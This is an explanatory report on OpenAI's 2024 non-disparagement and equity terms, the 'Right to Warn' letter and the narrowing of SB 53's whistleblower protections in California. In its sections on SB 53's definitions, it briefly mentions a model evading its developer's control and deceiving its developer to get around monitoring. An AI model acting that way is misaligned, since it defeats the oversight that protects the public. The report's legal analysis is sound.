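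Whether employees received anything in return for their silence is harder to decide. The Aestas agreement supports the view in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* that a general release does not normally include a promise of silence. The agreement required a release of claims about matters "up to and including" the employee's departure, not a promise about future speech. OpenAI could have replied that the release had to be "acceptable" to it, and that it would accept only a form that included the promise. But a court would probably not have read that word as permission to add any obligation the company liked, so the release of claims was more likely to be enforceable than the promise of silence.

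It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have cancelled the units of someone who refused to sign anything, because the units were always subject to the 60-day condition and no California precedent clearly treats them as wages. Aestas was a Delaware company, so OpenAI might have tried to have Delaware law applied to the cancellation. Delaware law would have helped OpenAI, because in January 2024 the state's Supreme Court let the finance firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold deferred payments from former partners who competed with it.

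The threat to exclude people from tender offers would have been the hardest to defeat. A company does not normally owe its shareholders a chance to sell, and the Aestas agreement expressly let OpenAI choose the sellers. An employee could have argued that OpenAI had to use that discretion in good faith and that punishing someone for refusing to sign was bad faith. A court might have agreed, but the employee would have had to prove why the company left them out.

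Lawyers who commented in 2024 differed mostly because they were considering different terms. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" with its control over resales but was far from alone. He said private companies usually keep a lot of discretion over such sales.

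OpenAI could probably have bought much of the silence it wanted by offering new money instead of threatening vested equity, and by following section 12964.5. A senior manager who accepted such an offer might have had to stay silent for life about lawful decisions, even reckless ones.

### Whom OpenAI released

OpenAI retreated in stages. Altman and other executives took questions from staff on 22 May, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports. The next day, in a message quoted by CNBC, the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

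The exception for mutual clauses left some former employees bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released only as a "majority" of past employees. People with mutual clauses may also have had the weakest legal case, because OpenAI's promise not to disparage them counts as something given in return.

OpenAI's release emails varied. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from around the end of May 2024, collected reports from former staff. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. OpenAI told some that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It told others that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but did not mention the secrecy clause. One person who had worked there in 2017, before staff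 held equity, noticed that announcing the release would mean admitting that the agreement existed, so they wrote to the company for permission first and got it.

Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also questioned whether OpenAI's email releasing her was valid, because her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. She probably had little to fear. Under California's Civil Code, a written release from an obligation is valid even if the other side gives nothing for it, and a court would be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone who had spoken in reliance on its email. A statement that the company "does not intend to enforce" an agreement offers less protection than a release, since the company could later change its intentions.

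### New rules for selling equity

OpenAI did not promise access to tender offers in any of these messages. In late May, one former employee asked whether the company would exclude anyone from a sale or force anyone to sell, and in what circumstances. CNBC reported on 11 June that he was still waiting for an answer.

OpenAI held three rounds of equity sales, in 2021, 2023 and the winter of 2023–24. Former staff usually sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, each former employee could sell no more than $2 million, while each current employee could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender and had to sell through separate deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved.

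OpenAI explained that the law required it to give the same information to everyone in a tender, and that earlier tenders had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. This is a reasonable ground for excluding a competitor's employees, but it does not explain the lower limit for a former employee who had left to teach. Treating people at competitors separately also exposed OpenAI to a challenge under section 16600, California's ban on restraining anyone's trade, and a lawyer who spoke to CNBC anonymously saw a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit on similar grounds. OpenAI said that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed, which is hard to reconcile with the documents that made eligibility depend on signing.

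Later in June, OpenAI changed its rules for selling shares. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people at competitors could join the official tenders. OpenAI also said it would not force buyouts at fair market value and would rewrite its equity documents to reflect this. Current staff would still sell first if investors wanted fewer shares than people offered.

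OpenAI applied looser rules in its next large share sale. In December, Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he held. OpenAI also began letting former employees donate equity to charity, an option previously limited to current staff, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

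These changes removed much of the unequal treatment, but OpenAI still decided when to hold a sale, and the amounts at stake grew. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported plans for a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, up from just over $80 billion in May 2024. When the sale took place in October 2025, more than 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

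### Why a void clause can still keep people quiet

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples signed OpenAI's release, holds $3 million in vested units and wants to publish a critical essay. A lawyer says there is a 90% chance that the promise of silence is void. The remaining 10% chance of losing the units is an expected loss of $300,000, and the essay earns the engineer nothing. Most people would also rather lose $300,000 for certain than take a 10% chance of losing nearly everything they own.

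Winning would also be expensive. The release sent disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, made each side pay half the cost and required the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, except where the law forbids it. California law restricts employers from shifting arbitration costs onto employees, but the engineer might have to argue that point too. Meanwhile, OpenAI could record the units as cancelled, or leave the engineer out of the next sale, without going to arbitration.

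The Government Accountability Office examined the wider problem in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026). Its staff interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can deter people from reporting wrongdoing if the agreements do not specify which reporting channels are allowed. Specialists also said that even an unenforceable agreement can have this effect, because employees may not know that it is unenforceable. Two added that the cost of a lawyer may also deter people. Of the four agencies, only the Securities and Exchange Commission reported taking direct action against restrictive agreements.

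The GAO chose its interviewees by judgement and did not measure how many people had stayed silent. It also studied reports to the government across all industries, and OpenAI's release did allow such reports. But the release put that permission in its fifth paragraph, among terms about lawsuits, and the promise not to disparage in its fourteenth. An anxious reader could easily have missed the connection between the two, the kind of confusion the specialists described.

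Barnes's account suggests that money is only part of the explanation. She had signed the release but wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her selling it, and she had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought that signing had probably still influenced her, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word and protect confidential information.

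She also thought other pressures did more to suppress criticism of the labs on safety. A lab can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Their confidentiality agreements also forbid criticism based on what they saw inside the company, and OpenAI's release of former staff in May 2024 did not lift that restriction.

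## From the "Right to Warn" letter to SB 53, June 2024 to September 2025

In May 2024, OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel vested equity, but lab employees still had little legal protection if they reported a danger that broke no law. Some asked the companies to fill that gap voluntarily, and others went to federal regulators and Congress. The legal change came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Shortly before SB 53 passed, legislators narrowed its whistleblower protections to employees in safety roles, dropping contractors and other employees.

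### What the letter asked of companies

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the company's exit papers, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

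The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Without effective government oversight, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," they wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Section 1102.5 has this limitation because it protects employees who report suspected violations of the law.

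The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies for four commitments. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism about risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Those words would cover exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation of shares. The commitment would also protect criticism of decisions that are lawful but reckless. California lets an employer pay a departing employee to withhold such criticism.

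The second was a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, the company would support open criticism and also let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protected its trade secrets.

The fourth and most ambitious commitment was that the company would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process, if the company had one, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Until such a process existed, they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

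A company could reasonably object that the letter does not explain who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the board considered an employee's warning and rejected it, the employee might still say the process had failed. The third commitment protects trade secrets but the fourth does not mention them, so it is unclear whether an employee could publish prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Employees would also struggle to enforce any of these promises unless the company wrote them into its contracts.

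### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

The signatories wrote that some of them feared retaliation because of past cases in the industry. Two months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He and the company disagree about why he was dismissed.

Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company formally warned him for it. When it fired him in April, he said, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

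OpenAI's immediate accusation was that Aschenbrenner had leaked information. According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a document about future safety measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he thought OpenAI had already made public.

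The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague over alleged leaks. In July, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She said the company disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Both accounts may be partly true, since OpenAI could have fired him over both the leak and the memo. Under *Lawson*, OpenAI would then have had to prove that it would have fired him even without the memo, but only if the memo was a protected disclosure. It probably was not, because weak security is not in itself illegal. Aschenbrenner would have had to connect it to a particular violation, such as a false statement to investors.

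### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post published a letter from other OpenAI whistleblowers to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked the agency to investigate whether OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements violated Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC.

The letter alleged four defects:

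- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves violated securities rules.

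If the agreements contained a waiver of whistleblower awards, the claim about awards was probably the strongest legally, because the SEC had already fined Monolith Resources over the same term. The first two claims are harder to reconcile with the exit release Vox published, which permitted reports to the government. But the complaint also covered other agreements, and OpenAI's documents varied from person to person.

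Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to the Post, said OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage whistleblowers. On 1 August he wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, to ask for the company's current agreements. OpenAI had told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. That reply did not address the allegation about awards. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, and it had announced no action against OpenAI over these agreements by the time SB 53 became law.

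### What Saunders told the Senate

William Saunders, a signatory of the letter, had resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024. On 17 September 2024, he described the exit papers to a Senate Judiciary hearing. The San Francisco Public Press quotes him telling senators what would happen to employees who refused to sign: "You would lose all the equity you had in the company." He said those who signed could not criticise OpenAI or tell anyone about the agreement.

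His testimony matches the documents that Vox had published in May and adds that, as a departing employee, he understood the threat to cover everything he had earned. Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, testified at the same hearing that a whistleblower faces a rich company's lawyers alone and that those lawyers will exploit the smallest mistake.

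David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who had advised California legislators, warned the senators that industry lobbyists arrive late in the legislative process and ask for changes that make a well-meant law meaningless, such as replacing "shall" with "may".

### SB 1047 and the veto

Newsom already had a California bill, SB 1047, to sign or veto. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had written it to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, the bill would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

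The bill's whistleblower terms let employees tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was violating the bill, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. For reports to regulators, this was close to what the open letter had asked for, but the bill did not protect people who went to the press.

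Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what the San Francisco Public Press describes as intense pressure from 165 opponents on the industry side. His stated reasons were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the whistleblower terms in his veto message, so the veto is not evidence that he thought them too broad.

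### The experts' options

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025.

The experts found that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report an appropriate topic, typically a violation of law, through an established procedure. They gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which could be plainly risky and still legal. They wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

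The San Francisco Public Press describes the report as recommending protection for all employees, contractors and third parties because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". The wording legislators received on which topics to protect is less firm and only offers an option. Supporters of SB 53 acknowledged that the report did not endorse any specific legislation. Legislators who left contractors out therefore ignored the experts' argument without breaking any rule the experts had set.

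### How SB 53 began

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, months before the experts finished their work. By the spring, its only provisions were a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and protections for whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model.

The 27 March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) let any employee report a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Employees could also report false or misleading statements about how the company managed such risks. As in SB 1047, "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the relevant risk.

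This definition described a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, along with certain supervisors and managers, so a freelance tester working alone might not have qualified. The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts protected board members, but the March text names only corporate officers. Because a director is not normally an officer, outside directors had at best a doubtful claim to protection.

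According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, the bill's sponsors argued that a safety hazard in an established industry usually violates an existing rule, so employees who report it are already protected. Because AI was almost unregulated, they said, an AI researcher who gave the same kind of warning could have no protection. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, and that the bill would make this emerging practice compulsory. No organisation had registered opposition in time for the hearing, and the committee approved the bill 13 to 0.

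In July Wiener added the transparency duties that give SB 53 its present name. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and describe the risks of new models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, the bill still protected employees and contractors, who could now also report violations of the new duties. A new, separate provision covered outside firms that help a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. The developer could not use a contract to stop such a firm or its employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. This would have closed the gap for a tester employed by a specialist evaluation company. By then the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments.

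### Three days in September

The main cuts to the whistleblower terms came between 2 and 5 September 2025. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, describes protections for "employees and contractors of large developers". The Legislature's equivalent analysis three days later describes protections for "employees of frontier model developers". The bill no longer covered contractors or unpaid advisers, and it had lost the separate term for outside firms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told its members that the bill would not protect third parties such as red-teamers and auditors.

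The new version also protected only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The March version had applied nearly the same test to contractors but not to ordinary employees. The drafters dropped contractors from the bill and applied the test to employees. They also changed "involved with" to "responsible for", a stricter standard that may exclude an engineer who sometimes helps the safety team.

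A narrower definition of "critical safety incident" made the test even harder to meet. The July amendments would have counted any theft of a model's weights, but the final text counts theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control of a model must also cause death or injury, whereas in July property damage was enough. The final text also dropped a category for the first time a model reached a company's own danger threshold. A lab could use these changes to argue that an employee who guards model weights against theft works on security, not on the risk of a critical safety incident. The employee could reply that a stolen model might well lead to deaths.

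Covered employees could previously report that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, but they now needed reasonable cause to believe that those activities posed "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. The new text also excluded some dangers from the definition of catastrophic risk, including those arising from lawful activity of the federal government. An employee worried about a lawful military use of a model would need another basis for a report.

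The amendments did protect some people whom the July version had left out. That version applied only to companies above a revenue threshold, which the committee had set at $100 million and legislators later raised to $500 million. The September text protects covered employees at any developer that passes the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, so safety staff at a young company with a large training budget and few customers gained protection.

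| Version | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical harm | Violations of the bill; an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if legal | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner |
| Experts' options, June 2025 | Employees, contractors and third parties | Risky conduct that breaks no law, reported in good faith | No fixed list |
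| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | All employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risk | A critical risk; false or misleading statements about managing it | Attorney General; federal authorities; an employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Employees and contractors of large developers; separate terms for outside risk-assessment firms and their staff | A catastrophic risk; violations of the transparency rules | As in March, plus a person with authority over the employee; outside firms could also report to the developer |
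| SB 53, 5 September 2025, as signed | Covered employees only | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Attorney General; federal authorities; a person with authority over the employee; a covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |

As the last entry in the table shows, the July text would have let an employee report to any colleague with the power to investigate. The final text requires that colleague to be a covered employee too, unless the colleague has authority over the person reporting. This change attracted little comment. As a result of it, a safety researcher who takes a concern to a company lawyer may have to show that the lawyer is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

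SB 53 protects reports made before harm occurs as well as after it, as Wiener said in November 2025. A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger before anyone is hurt, or a violation of a transparency rule that has hurt nobody. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it describes the law as protecting employees only after harm has occurred, except where they predict a catastrophe. Most types of critical safety incident do require harm, but these incidents determine who is covered and what companies must report to the state, not what a covered employee may report.

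SB 53 covered fewer people in September 2025 than it had in July. For example, three people might warn the Attorney General before a model's release that it gives expert-level help with making a pathogen: the head of the lab's biological testing, a product engineer who saw the results in a meeting, and someone at an outside firm that ran some of the tests. The July version covered all three. The September version covered the head of testing but not the outside tester, and it covered the engineer only if the engineer's job included managing such risks.

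The engineer could still rely on section 1102.5, which is not limited to safety staff, when reporting a suspected violation of the new transparency rules. After *Brown*, an outside tester who works as an independent contractor probably has neither protection.

### The arguments over the cuts

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. If the law protected too many people, he said, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the labs' desire to keep their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers.

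The concern about trade secrets does not explain these cuts very well. Every version, including the July term for outside firms, protected only reports to officials and people inside the company, so none protected a leak to a newspaper or a competitor. The final bill also exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before sharing those reports. Contractors who test a model know its secrets whether or not a whistleblower law applies to them. Removing their protection makes them less likely to report confidentially to the state, but does little to stop someone who intends to sell the information.

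The risk of misuse is a better argument for excluding contractors, but the bill already had safeguards against it. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a weak report and then claim retaliation, and even a bad claim costs money to defend. Protecting more groups makes such claims more likely, and contractors often work for several competing companies. The bill required reasonable cause for a report, and it let the company defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same action without the report. If those safeguards are too weak to stop bad claims by contractors, they are also too weak to stop bad claims by safety staff, whom the bill continued to protect.

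The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association went further, arguing in a joint letter that California should not rewrite whistleblower law for a single industry. They wrote that existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, which gives everyone a clear standard. They thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for a research field whose experts disagree about what is risky. The Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint about the definition of catastrophic risk.

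The groups' worry about vagueness is reasonable, because two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about the danger. But in their joint letter, the groups also claimed that existing law covered whistleblowing about AI safety, and they cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is about fraud, as an example of a law that protects reports of dangers to public health. Their clear line would also have excluded dangers that broke no law, which the bill was meant to cover.

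The narrowing of the bill disappointed supporters of the earlier drafts. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers, called it concerning and argued that the broadest possible definition best protects whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections and complained that the bill now covered only certain people in certain parts of an AI company, and only certain catastrophic threats. Both organisations still appeared among the bill's supporters on 11 September, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

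An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk would cause enough damage, so Rosenberg overstated the burden when she said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove it. Her objection to the limits on who qualifies is stronger. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. An employee may have to litigate whether the act covers their job before a court considers whether the company retaliated.

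Comparison with other industries also supports the critics. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of hazards before anyone is hurt. California's health care law covers patients too. Protection for reports of dangers that break no law, which Wiener described as a bold new step, was new for AI companies but already existed in those older laws.

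### Who asked for the changes

The public record doesn't show who asked for each cut. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said only that the changes addressed "opposition concerns". At the hearing on 11 September, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including Newsom's administration. Adam Billen of Encode said the final amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Neither linked any person or company to the removal of contractors.

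The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the cuts. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people or organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet before the vote and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Anthropic publicly supported the bill and praised its "clear whistleblower protections". None of this shows that either organisation asked for the cuts. TechNet and its allies still objected to the whistleblower section after the cuts.

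The cuts to the whistleblower terms received almost no discussion at the hearing. In his opening summary, Wiener mentioned the terms only to explain that they would apply more broadly than some of the bill's other duties. He did not mention contractors, and no member asked about them, although the committee's written analysis listed their removal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, praised the protection for reports of a specific and substantial danger and said she believed it had been in the bill since the beginning, though the March and July versions had used broader wording.

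The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

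## What SB 53 has protected since January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, safety staff at the companies SB 53 covers have been able to report certain grave dangers without showing that anyone broke the law. SB 53 also protects other employees indirectly. The act made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety rules or mislead the public about them, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports either violation. SB 53 did not add any protection for talking to a journalist.

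### Danger reports and violation reports

The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces them with the rest of the act, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) shows no change to the definitions since they took effect.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or violation. They must report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

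Other employees can make only violation reports. Their protection comes from section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact for them.

The transparency rules require a large developer to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and to follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they must also report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

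The duty to follow the framework may be the most useful to employees. A large developer now breaks the law if it releases a model without following its framework, and an engineer in any department can report it. Newsom's experts had used such a release as an example of risky conduct that could be legal. But companies write their own frameworks, and one that promises only to consider appropriate testing would be hard to violate.

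Tech Policy Press questioned whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this hardly matters because the US Attorney General is a federal authority and so a permitted recipient anyway. The Institute for Law & AI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so an employee who wants to brief a senator's staff would be safer also reporting to the Attorney General.

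### How large the danger has to be

A danger report must concern a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
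- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage, so an employee cannot count predicted losses in the company's share price toward the $1 billion. Unlike the rest of SB 53, the definition covers any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including one trained with less computing power than the act's threshold for a frontier model.

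The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not serious enough to report. It also points out that a model could threaten hundreds of people through separate incidents at different times, none of which would reach the threshold. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, however much damage it does. That exclusion is hard to defend, because a criminal using a model as a tool is a more familiar threat than a model attacking on its own.

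Even a risk of losses above $1 billion may not be enough to qualify for protection, because the danger must also be to public health or safety. Suppose tests show that a model could steal $2 billion from banks without human direction. This meets the definition of catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that a theft that injures nobody does not endanger health or safety.

The best defence of the thresholds is that they answer the industry groups' complaint about vagueness. Researchers who disagree about what is "dangerous" may still agree that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen could kill more than 50 people. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, not proof that the death toll would exceed 50. The thresholds also don't apply to reports of violations. This defence is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, which can do serious damage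 far below the $1 billion threshold.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Tech Policy Press compares this to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still damaged people's health. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A state has good reason to avoid supervising lawful federal operations, and the exclusion does not cover everything a developer does for the government. If a large developer broke its own framework while preparing a model for the military, an employee could still report the violation, unless a federal contract required the breach.

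### Warnings before anyone is hurt

SB 53 can protect employees who report a danger before any harm occurs. The section that protects reports refers to a danger resulting from a risk, and an employee can have reasonable cause to believe a risk exists before anything has happened. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from the California legal publisher CEB, also describes the law as covering "potential or actual" catastrophic risks. The San Francisco Public Press and Tech Policy Press read SB 53 as protecting most reports only after harm because they treated the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, but the section that protects reports does not mention incidents.

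The criticism is more accurate when an employee complains that the company failed to report an incident to the state. A company must report an incident only after it occurs, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, so the complaint will usually be about something that has already hurt people. The fourth kind, which doesn't require actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

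SB 53 also does not protect reports of every risk that employees are hired to prevent. Suppose a security engineer fears that thieves will steal a model's weights and cause $20 million in damage. Such a theft would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the damage is far too small for the risk to count as catastrophic. To be protected, the engineer would have to find a violation to report, such as the company ignoring the security practices in its framework.

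Ganz and Koch make a better criticism of the timing in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Companies have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they do not have to alert the state to a specific new danger from a released model until it causes harm. Until then, an employee may be the only person who knows about the danger and has a protected way to warn the state. Ganz and Koch hope the Office of Emergency Services will solve this by requiring detailed assessments, but the act gives the office little power to do so because it lets companies design the assessments.

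### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 contains two definitions of "critical safety incident" that treat stolen model weights differently. The definition in the Business and Professions Code, which determines what companies must report, counts a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which determines who is a covered employee, also counts a theft that leads to damage to or loss of property. An employee who guards model weights therefore has a fairly strong claim to be covered, even if nobody expects a theft to cause deaths.

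The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the term broadly enough to include anyone with some responsibility for information security. A court could also limit it to the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. The act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broader reading. But "responsible for" suggests an assigned duty, so a product engineer who once volunteered for a red-teaming exercise would have a weak claim.

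The people responsible for these risks are likely to make the best-informed reports, which is one argument for the restriction. This justifies protecting them, but it does not justify giving less protection to a well-informed colleague on another team. A company might also give its safety staff narrower job descriptions, but the test depends on what an employee is responsible for, so the employee could use emails and meeting records to show that the real job was wider.

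A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, and this duty may help settle who is covered. The developer can either post a notice in its workplaces and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and obtain an acknowledgement. A company that sends written notices has to decide who gets them, and an employee who received one could use it as evidence of being covered. Leaving someone off the list would not remove their protection, because coverage depends on their responsibilities.

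An employee who is unsure whether SB 53 covers their job can instead report a violation, if there is one. Section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who report that the company broke its framework.

### Which companies have to comply

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

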